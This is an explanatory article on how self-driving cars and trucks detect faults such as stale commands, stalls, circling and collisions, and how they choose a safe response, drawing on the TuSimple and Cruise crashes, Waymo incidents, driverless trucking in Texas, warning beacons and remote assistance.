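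A watchdog detects that a program has stopped, but a program can run on time and still use old data. A camera process may crash while the planner keeps working from its last image. The usual protection is to stamp each message with the time of its creation and reject any that is too old:

age = t(now) − t(stamp)

Robotaxi companies publish little about their own health checks. One of the fuller accounts is a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent, which General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, released with its lawyers' report on a crash in San Francisco (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's cars monitored their critical hardware and software continuously and sorted faults into five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car finished its shift and then went for service. In the second, it completed the current trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returned for repair. In the third,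 it pulled over. In the fourth, the car had lost part of its main driving system, so a secondary system slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, it had lost the main system entirely and stopped quickly in its lane.

Grading faults this way makes sense because stopping a car in traffic for a minor fault creates a new hazard. Some of the checks worked. Early on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car requested recalibration of its right front camera, and by noon technicians had cleaned its sensors and confirmed the repair. That evening, the car hit a pedestrian. It was not in a degraded state just before the collision, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed.

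### A steering command two and a half minutes old

A vehicle that does not check its own state can crash, as one developed by the self-driving truck company TuSimple did on 6 April 2022. The truck was travelling along Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and an engineer on board. When they tried to switch on the ADS, the truck veered left into a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

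The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) cites the company's internal report. According to the report, someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the ADS before engaging it, so the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The system should have erased the command. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes TuSimple's filing with NHTSA, which is compatible with the internal report and states that the computer had not been initialised and the ADS was not functional.

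If the truck had kept going at 65 mph during that time, the command was meant for a stretch of road about 2.7 miles back.

TuSimple blamed the crash on human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that this was misleading, because the ADS had turned the wheel and common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They named three: the system should not let anyone engage it when it isn't working properly, should ignore commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old, and should never turn that sharply at 65 mph.

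The limit on sharp turns is useful because it works even if the others fail. Sideways acceleration in a curve is v²/R, where v is the speed and R is the radius. A turn with a 20-metre radius needs about 2.2 metres per second squared at 15 mph, which is comfortable. At 65 mph it needs about 42, far more than tyres can provide, so software can reject the command as impossible without checking how old it is.

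The researchers have the better argument. The people in the cab made a mistake, but TuSimple responded by changing the software so that nobody can engage the ADS unless the computer is fully functional. If a software check can prevent the mistake, its absence was a design weakness. The Truckers Report carries TuSimple's statement that the federal truck regulator later cleared the company without penalties, but that doesn't change whether the design was weak.

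The damage was slight because the safety driver took the wheel. TuSimple reported a scuffed tyre and a broken radar unit. A driverless truck has nobody to take over, and TuSimple had already made an 80-mile driverless trip in Arizona four months earlier.

### Why a timer alone is slow

A stationary robotaxi is usually waiting at a light or in a queue. The simplest way to detect that it is stuck is to start a timer whenever it stops and raise an alarm if it hasn't moved after a set time.

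Suppose one stop in 500 is a true stall, and ordinary stops last 30 seconds on average, with durations that follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an ordinary stop lasts longer than t seconds is then e^(−t/30), while a stalled car stays put however long the timer runs. The odds that the car is stuck are

odds(stuck) = (1/499) × e^(t/30)

After 120 seconds the exponential is about 54.6, so the odds of a real stall are 0.11, a probability of about 10%. After 240 seconds the odds are about 6 to 1, or 86%. An alarm set at 120 seconds would therefore go off for about nine ordinary stops for every real stall. Waiting until 240 seconds removes nearly all of those false alarms, but by then the car may have blocked a lane for four minutes.

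Other evidence can reveal sooner that the robotaxi is stuck. If other cars are driving round it, and that is 20 times more likely when it is stuck than when it isn't, the odds that it is stuck rise at 120 seconds from 0.11 to about 2.2, a probability of 69%. The timer alone would take another 90 seconds to raise the odds that much.

Real traffic doesn't fit this model so neatly, because a freight train at a level crossing or a crowd leaving a stadium can hold up a working car for many minutes. If ordinary stops average 60 seconds on a busy evening, a 240-second wait gives only a 10% probability that the car is stuck. The ADS needs a time limit that depends on where it is, and at a traffic light it would do better to count green lights than seconds. Long queues also drain the battery. According to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026), some Waymos ran out of charge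 in the 2026 Fourth of July gridlock and blocked traffic in San Francisco.

### Cars that stayed put

In a TikTok video of 20 May 2026, a driver named Emily said that two Waymos had kept her stuck at a traffic light for 50 minutes. Motor1 reported in June that she had called 911 and put the wait at "probably 10 light cycles". The two figures are hard to reconcile, since ten cycles in 50 minutes would mean five minutes per cycle and most traffic lights take a minute or two. The video lasts 91 seconds, so it can't confirm either figure.

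Even ten cycles of 90 seconds would be 15 minutes, though, and under the assumptions above, a timer could identify a stall with more than 99% confidence after six cycles. The cars may not have detected that they were stuck, or they may have detected it and been waiting for help, and a driver behind them could not tell which.

Cars in a queue can also fail to detect that they are stuck. In November 2026, a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger (2026) reports in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* that the van had apparently parked in a traffic lane and that a double solid line had kept the Waymos from passing it. If so, the first car had the best evidence that the van was parked, because each car behind it was following another stationary car, as in an ordinary queue. The operator's servers could have detected the problem more easily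 than the cars by comparing the progress of all 23.

The Miami Herald reported that three Waymos stopped side by side at a broken traffic light in Atlanta that was flashing red, blocking one direction of the road. American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, so they stop and then go when it is clear. It is unclear why the cars didn't go. They may have been waiting for a green light, a gap in traffic or a remote assistant.

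### Cars that circled or pushed through

A stall timer never starts if the car keeps moving. A Waymo taking Mike Johns to Phoenix's airport circled a car park eight times, by his count. NBC DFW's *Waymo driverless robotaxi sends airport passenger spinning in circles* places the incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 9 December 2024.

The car's wheels, motor and steering were apparently all doing what the software told them to. Only its lack of progress showed the problem. One way to measure progress is

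progress = reduction in remaining distance / distance driven

A car that drives eight 100-metre loops and ends no closer to its destination scores zero. A car on a legitimate detour can also score zero for a while, so the check needs to cover a few minutes of driving or include a rule about passing the same point several times.

Some check detected the problem without Johns, the passenger, contacting support. A Waymo employee called the car because of a notification that it "might be experiencing some routing issue", according to Bacon in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*. This did not immediately solve the problem, because the employee could not control the car and asked Johns to use the app. Waymo put the delay at five minutes and later completed a scheduled software update.

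Waymo has described the fault only as a routing issue. In ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), Johns suspects that the airport's layout confused the car. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the car park was in Scottsdale and the airport is in Phoenix.

In August 2026, a video from Austin showed a Tesla robotaxi turning right into a corner that bollards had closed off to protect pedestrians. It sat for several seconds, then hit two of the bollards while trying to squeeze between them. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* reports that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024. The article presumes that the car stopped because it had detected that it was stuck, and describes it as unable to reverse. The video can't confirm either point, or show whether the software or a remote operator chose to go forward.

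Pushing through an obstacle is sometimes right. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo got stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing. It reversed through a gate arm and got clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The gate was damaged, but there is no report that a train hit the car. It is unclear whether reversing through the gate was the software's decision. Staying put risked a collision with a train in San Diego, but only a blocked corner in Austin.

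### Detecting a collision

After a bump, the ADS has to determine whether it has hit something, what it was and where. In San Francisco, two Waymos turning round on a dead-end street made what the company called "minor contact at low speed". They stayed put and blocked a third, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The Daily Dot reported that Waymo says its cars can detect a collision and alert support staff, and that a car may keep driving to reach a safe place to stop. Clearing the road is sensible after scraping another bumper, but it can cause serious harm if the car has hit a person.

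Cruise's cars had a collision detection system that combined several data streams and registered a collision when they crossed a threshold. It then estimated the collision's severity, partly from the type of object and the side of the car it hit. Depending on the estimate, the car stayed where it was or pulled over. As a precaution, the system treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian.

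### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light near Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The table combines Exponent's timings with those in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a study by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon.

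| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The ADS correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The ADS orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
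| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed. It also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her, and that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds earlier. Koopman argues that the car should have treated both the pedestrian stopped in the next lane and the collision there as warnings.

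After the impact, the ADS registered a collision but placed it on the side of the car. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars that the collision system relied on, leaving only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view. The system also lost her classification, but this didn't affect its response because it treated unclassified objects as pedestrians. The wrong position did affect the response, because the system would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision but rated a side collision as less severe and chose to pull over.

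Even with the side-collision error, the car should not have moved, because it was already in the outermost lane and so met the location requirement for pulling over. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the ADS determined that it still had to reach an acceptable place to stop. Exponent called the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still.

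The vehicle reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. The left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the ADS briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman puts the slipping wheel's speed at perhaps 20 mph, which would make its slip at least (20 − 7.7) / 20, or about 0.6.

A basic self-check finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the accumulated difference put the car in a degraded state. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked without the car recognising that a person was there, which is a good argument for having such checks alongside cameras and lidar. But the check was slow, and the car then braked gently, taking three more seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of no more than 1.2 metres per second squared.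 Hard braking would have stopped it in about half a second.

### Waiting before moving again

The car paused for about a twentieth of a second before it moved off. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in slightly delayed video and heard the bumps. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi blockages may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly.

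Waiting ten seconds would have added little danger on a street with a 25 mph limit, and would probably have given someone enough time to keep the car still, although a remote connection can fail. A stationary car can be hit from behind, but Cruise had already accepted that risk by designing the car to stay put after a frontal collision with a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

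Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023, after the California DMV suspended its permits. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the collision detection software that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise had installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting service. The report describes no change to the map or to how long a car waits for remote staff.

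Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet driving a million miles a week would average one every 10 to 100 weeks.

The repair deals with a person lying in front of the car. Koopman proposes a broader rule that after a collision, the car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's lidars could not detect objects well close to the car or beneath it, so under this rule a car with the same sensors would often have to stay still until a person had checked.

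## Choosing a safe response in a car and in a truck

Once an ADS has detected trouble, it still has to choose a response that suits the fault, the place and whatever is around the vehicle. In October 2023, a Cruise car detected a collision and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over, which is normally a good way to end a trip.

| Response | Reason to choose it | When it goes wrong |
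|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance | The vehicle keeps heading for the hazard |
| Reroute | Avoids the hazard and completes the trip | The warning comes after the last turning |
| Reverse | The vehicle has just driven safely over the road behind it | Traffic or people have closed in behind |
| Pull over | Clears the lane for everyone else | The roadside is flooded, occupied or too narrow |
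| Stop in the lane | Needs the least time and working equipment | Other traffic runs into the vehicle or can't get past |
| Go on to a safer place | Gets the vehicle off a bridge, out of a tunnel or clear of fast traffic | The fault gets worse on the way |

Stopping in the lane takes little more than working brakes, while pulling over also takes steering, a clear view to the side and a correct map of the lane's edge, which Cruise's car didn't have. If a fault is spreading, an ADS that delays may be left able only to stop in its lane.

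### Places where a vehicle should not stop

A live freeway lane is the most common bad place to stop. Suppose a car stops in a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour. Over the next five minutes, 125 drivers come up behind it, and each has to brake or change lanes in time. If one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a crash is

125 × 1/10,000 = 1.25%

The failure rate is made up, and once a queue forms, the danger moves to the back of it. But the risk still grows with every minute the car stays where it is.

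A vehicle on a rail crossing has much less time. US rules require crossing signals to start at least 20 seconds before a train arrives, and a loaded freight train can need more than a mile to stop. The best protection is to stay off the tracks until there is room on the far side for the whole vehicle, as US law already requires of truck drivers. A vehicle already on the rails should keep moving if it can, even with a fault that would justify stopping anywhere else.

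A robotaxi may also stop for a good reason, such as smoke or a hose across the road, and block an approaching fire engine. The car then needs to move a few metres to let the engine through. Rolling into a driveway may be safe even when continuing the trip isn't, so the ADS has to assess the two movements separately.

Floodwater can turn a good stopping place into a bad one. If the water rises 1 cm a minute on a ramp that climbs 5 cm per metre, its edge advances 20 cm a minute. If a car stops at the edge and waits ten minutes for help, the water will move two metres further up the ramp. If the car first reversed 10 metres up the ramp, it would be 50 cm higher, and the water would take 50 minutes to reach it.

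A car that has stopped on railway tracks or in rising water has therefore not reached a minimal risk condition.

### How likely the danger has to be

In most places, stopping is fairly safe but inconvenient, so the ADS must judge whether the danger is likely enough to justify a stop. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, F the loss from a needless stop, and M the loss from failing to stop for a real hazard. For simplicity, we assume that a correct stop and an uneventful drive have zero loss.

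Stopping costs F if the road was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Driving on costs M if the hazard is real, so its expected cost is pM. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, then F = 1, M = 200 and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The car should therefore stop even when the water has a 99% chance of being harmless, because the remaining 1% is above the threshold.

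A ratio of 200 is probably too low for deep floodwater. If a needless stop costs $50 in delay and staff time, that ratio puts the cost of a miss at $10,000, which is less than the price of a robotaxi and doesn't include harm to anyone inside. A higher ratio would lower the threshold further.

The threshold also depends on where the car is. On the freeway described above, any stop carries a 1.25% chance of a crash. If that crash is as costly as a miss, it adds 0.0125 × 200 = 2.5 to the cost of stopping, whether or not the hazard is real. The threshold rises to

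(1 + 2.5) / 201 ≈ 1.7%

On railway tracks, the added harm from stopping may be larger than M, and then no probability is high enough to justify stopping. An ADS that uses the same threshold on every road will make the wrong choice in some of these places.

The formula requires a true probability, but the scores that neural networks produce often aren't true probabilities. Engineers have to check the scores against outcomes. Among scenes that the software rates at 0.5%, about one in 200 should turn out to be dangerous. This check takes a lot of data, because even 1,000 such scenes would contain only about five dangerous ones.

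### Twenty needless stops for each flood

A threshold this low has a price. Suppose a fleet meets 2,001 wet patches of road, of which one is an untraversable flood. Its monitor detects 99% of untraversable floods and raises a false alarm at 1% of harmless patches. The expected numbers of alarms are

real: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false: 2,000 × 0.01 = 20

The fleet therefore makes about 20 needless stops for each necessary one. The probability of danger after an alarm is 0.99 / 20.99, or 4.7%.

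The cars are right to stop at every alarm, even though about 19 in 20 are false, because the 4.7% chance that an alarm is real is more than nine times the threshold of 0.5%. The table compares this policy with some alternatives, using the same penalties of 1 and 200.

| Policy | Needless stops | Expected misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| Stop at every wet patch | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
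| Stop at every alarm | 20 | 0.01 | 22 |
| Stop at every alarm, with fewer false alarms but only 80% detection | 2 | 0.2 | 42 |

### Why operators are tempted to tune towards driving on

The last row shows what happens when an operator makes the monitor less sensitive. False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% of harmless patches, and detection falls from 99% to 80%. The total cost nearly doubles, but the change may look like a clear improvement to the people running the service.

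Suppose the fleet meets its 2,001 wet patches every month. The change prevents 18 needless stops a month, which means fewer stranded passengers, blocked streets and calls to support staff. But misses become 20 times more frequent, from about one every eight years to one every five months. A one-month trial would have an 80% chance of passing without a miss, so the company could easily conclude that the change had no downside.

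Outside pressure also favours driving on, because residents and city officials complain when robotaxis block streets but not about dangers the cars might later miss. Koopman's explanation of why Cruise hurried to clear the road fits this pattern, as do Waymo's school bus failures.

Gathering more evidence is a better way to reduce needless stops. Suppose a second check, such as comparing the water's edge with a dry map of the road, confirms 99% of real floods and dismisses 95% of false alarms. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, the fleet makes one needless stop instead of 20, detects 98% of floods and has a total cost of about 5. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a surface that looks like wet asphalt can mislead both checks.

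### Slowing down and then driving on

Slowing down is a sensible start to almost any response because it gives the car time for a second check. It becomes a problem when the car then drives on without having learned anything new, as Waymo's car seems to have done in San Antonio. Slowing can be worse than both driving on and stopping, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise when the evidence is uncertain.

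Suppose slowing costs 0.2 when the road is safe. In deep water it does little good, because a car that enters slowly can still float, so it might reduce the cost of a miss only from 200 to 190. The three expected costs are

drive on: 200p

slow and continue: 0.2(1 − p) + 190p

stop: 1 − p

Slowing is better than continuing only when the probability p is above about 2%, and better than stopping only when p is below about 0.4%, so it is never the best choice.

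Slowing helps much more in a construction zone than in a flood because it gives the car and the workers time to avoid each other. If slowing cut the harm of a miss from 200 to 50, it would be the best response for any probability between about 0.13% and 1.6%. So Waymo's June remedy, which slows a car that may be in a freeway construction zone, makes more sense than slowing for a flood.

### How far ahead a truck has to detect a hazard

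A heavy truck has to make these decisions much earlier than a robotaxi in a city. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The table uses a delay of half a second.

| Vehicle | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25 mph | 6 m/s² | 16 m |
| Car | 65 mph | 6 m/s² | 85 m |
| Truck | 65 mph | 3 m/s² | 155 m |
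| Truck | 65 mph | 2 m/s² | 226 m |

A truck can brake harder than this on a dry road in an emergency. But a driverless truck that relied on its hardest possible stop would have no margin for worn brakes, a slippery surface or a car following closely behind.

The half-second reaction time starts only after the software has recognised the hazard. If a monitor needs two seconds of data to do that, a truck at 65 mph travels 58 metres in the meantime. To stop in time with the gentler braking, the truck would need to pick up the first sign of trouble about 284 metres ahead.

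Small objects are hard to detect at such distances. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, its points are less than 3 cm apart at 16 metres but about 40 cm apart at 226 metres. At the longer distance, a strip of tyre tread on the road might return one point or none. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, says its long-range lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away. At 65 mph, a truck takes about 15 seconds to cover that distance, which is ample time to respond to a large object such as a stopped car, but a lidar's range is shorter for small, dark objects.

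A longer sensing range doesn't help when a hill or a bend hides the hazard. Under US design guidance, drivers on a 65 mph road should be able to see at least 645 feet (197 metres) ahead. A truck travelling at that speed could stop within that distance if it braked at 3 m/s², but not at 2 m/s². Slowing to 60 mph would be enough for the gentler braking, because the truck would then need about 193 metres to stop. Sensors mounted high on the cab also help on hills, but not on a bend with a wall beside it.

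Changing lanes takes perhaps six seconds, or about 175 metres at 65 mph, so it may be possible when stopping isn't. The next lane has to be free, and the truck has to check this before it needs to move.

Rerouting requires the earliest warning. A truck can't turn round on an Interstate highway or safely reverse to the last exit, so if the exits are five miles apart, it may need warning of a flood or closure five miles in advance. No sensor on the truck can detect a flood that far away, so the warning has to come from an official alert, a map update or another vehicle. When trucks follow each other along the same route, the one in front can warn the others, as long as it recognises the hazard.

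### Where driverless trucks stand in late 2026

Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. According to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), it had driven about 440,000 miles by June 2026, and the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. The fleet is still small. Aurora told the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US truck safety regulator, that it had 109 heavy trucks and expected more than 200 by the end of 2026.

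In July, Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks with the manufacturer International. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported that their hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles. Roush, which installs it, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

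Aurora's "driverless" trucks often had a person on board during their first year of service. Soon after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026) that the second-generation trucks run without an observer, and counted ten driverless routes across the southern United States. In July, PACCAR and Volvo were still reviewing whether to allow operation without an observer.

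Kodiak AI already runs trucks with nobody on board on oilfield roads in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, but not yet on highways. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run on Interstate 45 without the onboard observer taking control. The company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Kodiak AI (2026) put the readiness of its safety case at 93% that month. This figure measures the company's progress through its own safety argument, not the probability that the trucks are safe. On 1 December, Kodiak was still approaching its first driverless highway run, according to Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*.

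Trips on which the observer never takes control are good evidence of how a truck drives in normal conditions, but they provide little evidence of how it would respond to a burst tyre or a failed computer unless one happened during the trip. The observer may also notice problems without touching the controls, such as the smell of a hot brake or an unusual noise. A company that plans to remove the observer also needs to replace those checks.

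Volvo and its partners also launched a service in Texas, as FleetOwner's *Aurora sees ’27 revenues jumping 150% versus late this year* (2026) reported in October. In August, California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and Kodiak. This was days after the Teamsters union sued to have the state's rules repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Lockridge's *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026) described a September strategy from the federal Department of Transportation that includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and freight corridors across state lines.

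### Weather, tyres and trailers

Aurora limited its first driverless runs to daytime and good weather, and added night driving in July 2025. Rain affects a truck more than a car because the truck's stopping distance is already longer. On a 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston, a storm can form hours after the truck has left, so the operator needs places to wait along the route as well as a forecast for the departure point.

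Wind is a particular problem for trucks because a trailer has a large, flat side. By a rough calculation, a crosswind gust of about 70 mph could tip an empty 53-foot trailer that weighs 6.5 tonnes. The wind speed needed to tip a trailer grows with the square root of its weight, so a loaded trailer four times as heavy could withstand a gust twice as fast. A single wind limit for every trip would be too strict for full trailers or too lax for empty ones. The ADS could instead estimate the load from the pressure in the truck's air suspension and set the limit for each trip.

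Tractors also change trailers often. A typical combination has 18 tyres, eight of them on the trailer, and the trailer may have no sensors that the ADS can read. A human driver might see smoke in a mirror or feel the truck pulling to one side. Suppose a trailer brake sticks and drags with a force of 2,000 newtons. At 65 mph, it produces heat at a rate of

2,000 N × 29 m/s = 58,000 W

or 58 kilowatts, which can set a tyre on fire. The extra drag also makes the engine work harder, but an 18 mph headwind adds about 1,900 newtons and would look almost the same in the engine data. A temperature sensor near each wheel could distinguish the two quickly. Without one, the software could check whether the drag changes when the road bends, because the effect of the wind would change and that of the brake would not.

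These faults call for different responses. A truck with a dragging brake should stop within minutes, preferably away from dry grass. A truck that has lost one of a pair of trailer tyres may be able to continue slowly to a wide stopping place, since the other tyre still carries the load for a short time. If a front tyre bursts, the truck has to stay in its lane and slow down gradually, because hard braking or sharp steering could make it lose control. In 2022, Kodiak released a video of one of its trucks staying under control after a deliberate tyre blowout.

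Some faults are easier to find before the truck leaves. In 2022, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American truck inspectors and safety officials, introduced an enhanced inspection for autonomous trucks. Trained staff carry it out before dispatch. They can find a worn tyre or a loose air hose, but not a fault that develops during the trip, such as a puncture from a nail.

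The shoulder is often a poor place for a truck to stop. A standard Interstate shoulder is 10 feet wide and a truck is 8.5 feet wide, so even a truck parked at the very edge is only 18 inches from traffic. Many bridges and construction zones have a narrower shoulder or none. If the fault allows it, continuing to an exit or a rest area is usually better, and a good ADS would keep track of the nearest suitable place throughout the trip.

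### Warning triangles and cab-mounted beacons

A truck stopped on a shoulder also has to warn other drivers, and the US rule is written for trucks with somebody on board who can do so by hand. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) sets out the requirements. A driver who stops in a lane or on the shoulder, other than for traffic, must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. On a divided highway, they go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck.

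A driverless truck can't put out warning triangles. In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing amber beacons mounted on the cab instead. FMCSA (2024) refused because the companies had not shown that the beacons would be at least as safe. Aurora sued, but after it obtained a temporary waiver in October 2025, it planned to drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). Further waivers followed, and the last covered 10 July to 9 October 2026, according to FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026). Other companies could use the waivers too, and Kodiak did.

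*U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes the terms of a five-year exemption that took effect on 7 October 2026. The beacons must flash both forwards and backwards, have a backup power source and come on within five minutes of a stop. Trucks using the exemption may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Operators must file annual reports and notify FMCSA within five days of certain crashes that happen when the beacons are on or should be.

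Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that the industry welcomed the decision. But the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association opposed it. According to Cruz, the association argued that Aurora's evidence did not cover a wide enough range of weather, light, traffic and roads. Other critics worried about curves, hills and trailers that could block the light. A public comment reproduced by CDLLife warned that drivers might not recognise a stopped truck "until they are dangerously close".

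The operating record does little to answer these objections. Under the first waiver, Aurora used beacons on 34 trucks over more than 500,000 miles, with no collisions while the trucks were stopped and no beacon faults. At least some of those miles must have been supervised, because they exceed the total that Aurora had driven without a driver by the following June. More importantly, the beacons were on for less than 10 hours. With no crashes in 10 hours, the data can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of

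3 / 10 = 0.3 crashes per hour

or one every three hours or so. The true rate is surely far lower, but this record can't demonstrate it. The case for the beacons has to rest on other evidence, including two studies from 2022, one sponsored by Waymo and the other written by Aurora. FMCSA concluded that this evidence, together with the conditions it imposed, was enough to show equivalent safety.

FMCSA had received no crash reports under the waivers by 15 April 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the waivers required companies to report only crashes that happened when the beacons were on or should have been. It doesn't show how often trucks stopped needlessly, chose a bad place to stop or drove on with a fault. TuSimple's 2022 crash is still one of the few cases in which the public has learned in detail how a self-driving truck's own checks failed.

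Beacons can come on as soon as the truck starts to slow, while a driver may take several minutes to put out triangles and has to walk beside fast traffic to do it. Aurora also points out that triangles can fall over or blow away. On a straight, open road, a high flashing light is probably the better warning.

The critics are right about hills and bends, where a beacon on the cab can be hidden along with the rest of the truck. When something hides a stopped truck from approaching traffic, the driver must place a triangle between 100 and 500 feet back in that direction. A triangle at 500 feet (152 metres) gives an approaching truck nearly all of the 155 metres it needs to stop from 65 mph at 3 m/s². A driverless truck can partly make up for the missing triangle by using its map to avoid stopping just beyond a crest or a sharp bend. If its fault allows, it should keep driving until it reaches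 a place where traffic behind can see it clearly.

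## Calling for human help, and what happens when many vehicles call at once

A vehicle that has stopped in a safe place may still need a person to get it moving again. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied by letter. None disclosed how often its vehicles request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies.

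### One request from start to finish

In an example from Motional, a robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls in a pickup area. The car stops and sends a request to the company's centre in Las Vegas, with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. A remote worker views the scene through the car's exterior cameras and sensors, but cannot see into the cabin. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round the blockage. The ADS then checks the path again and moves the car only if the path is clear. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

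Waymo's software assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification. The task may be as simple as checking that a cabin is empty or as hard as finding a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds and then returns to a common pool. The cars send some requests as an extra check when they could have confidently continued without help, and the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A senior group called the Event Response Team handles collisions, dealings with police and towing.

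The companies differ most in where their staff work and whether those staff can move the vehicle themselves.

| Company | Where remote staff work | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Approve or suggest driving choices |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path |
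| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Change the car's path, nudge it forwards or back, or drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive, and it describes this as a last resort. The ADS has to grant access, and the car must be stopped or nearly stopped when remote driving begins. Waymo's 2 mph tool is for moving a stopped car off a high-speed road onto the shoulder. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

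Waymo was also the only company to give a staffing figure. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

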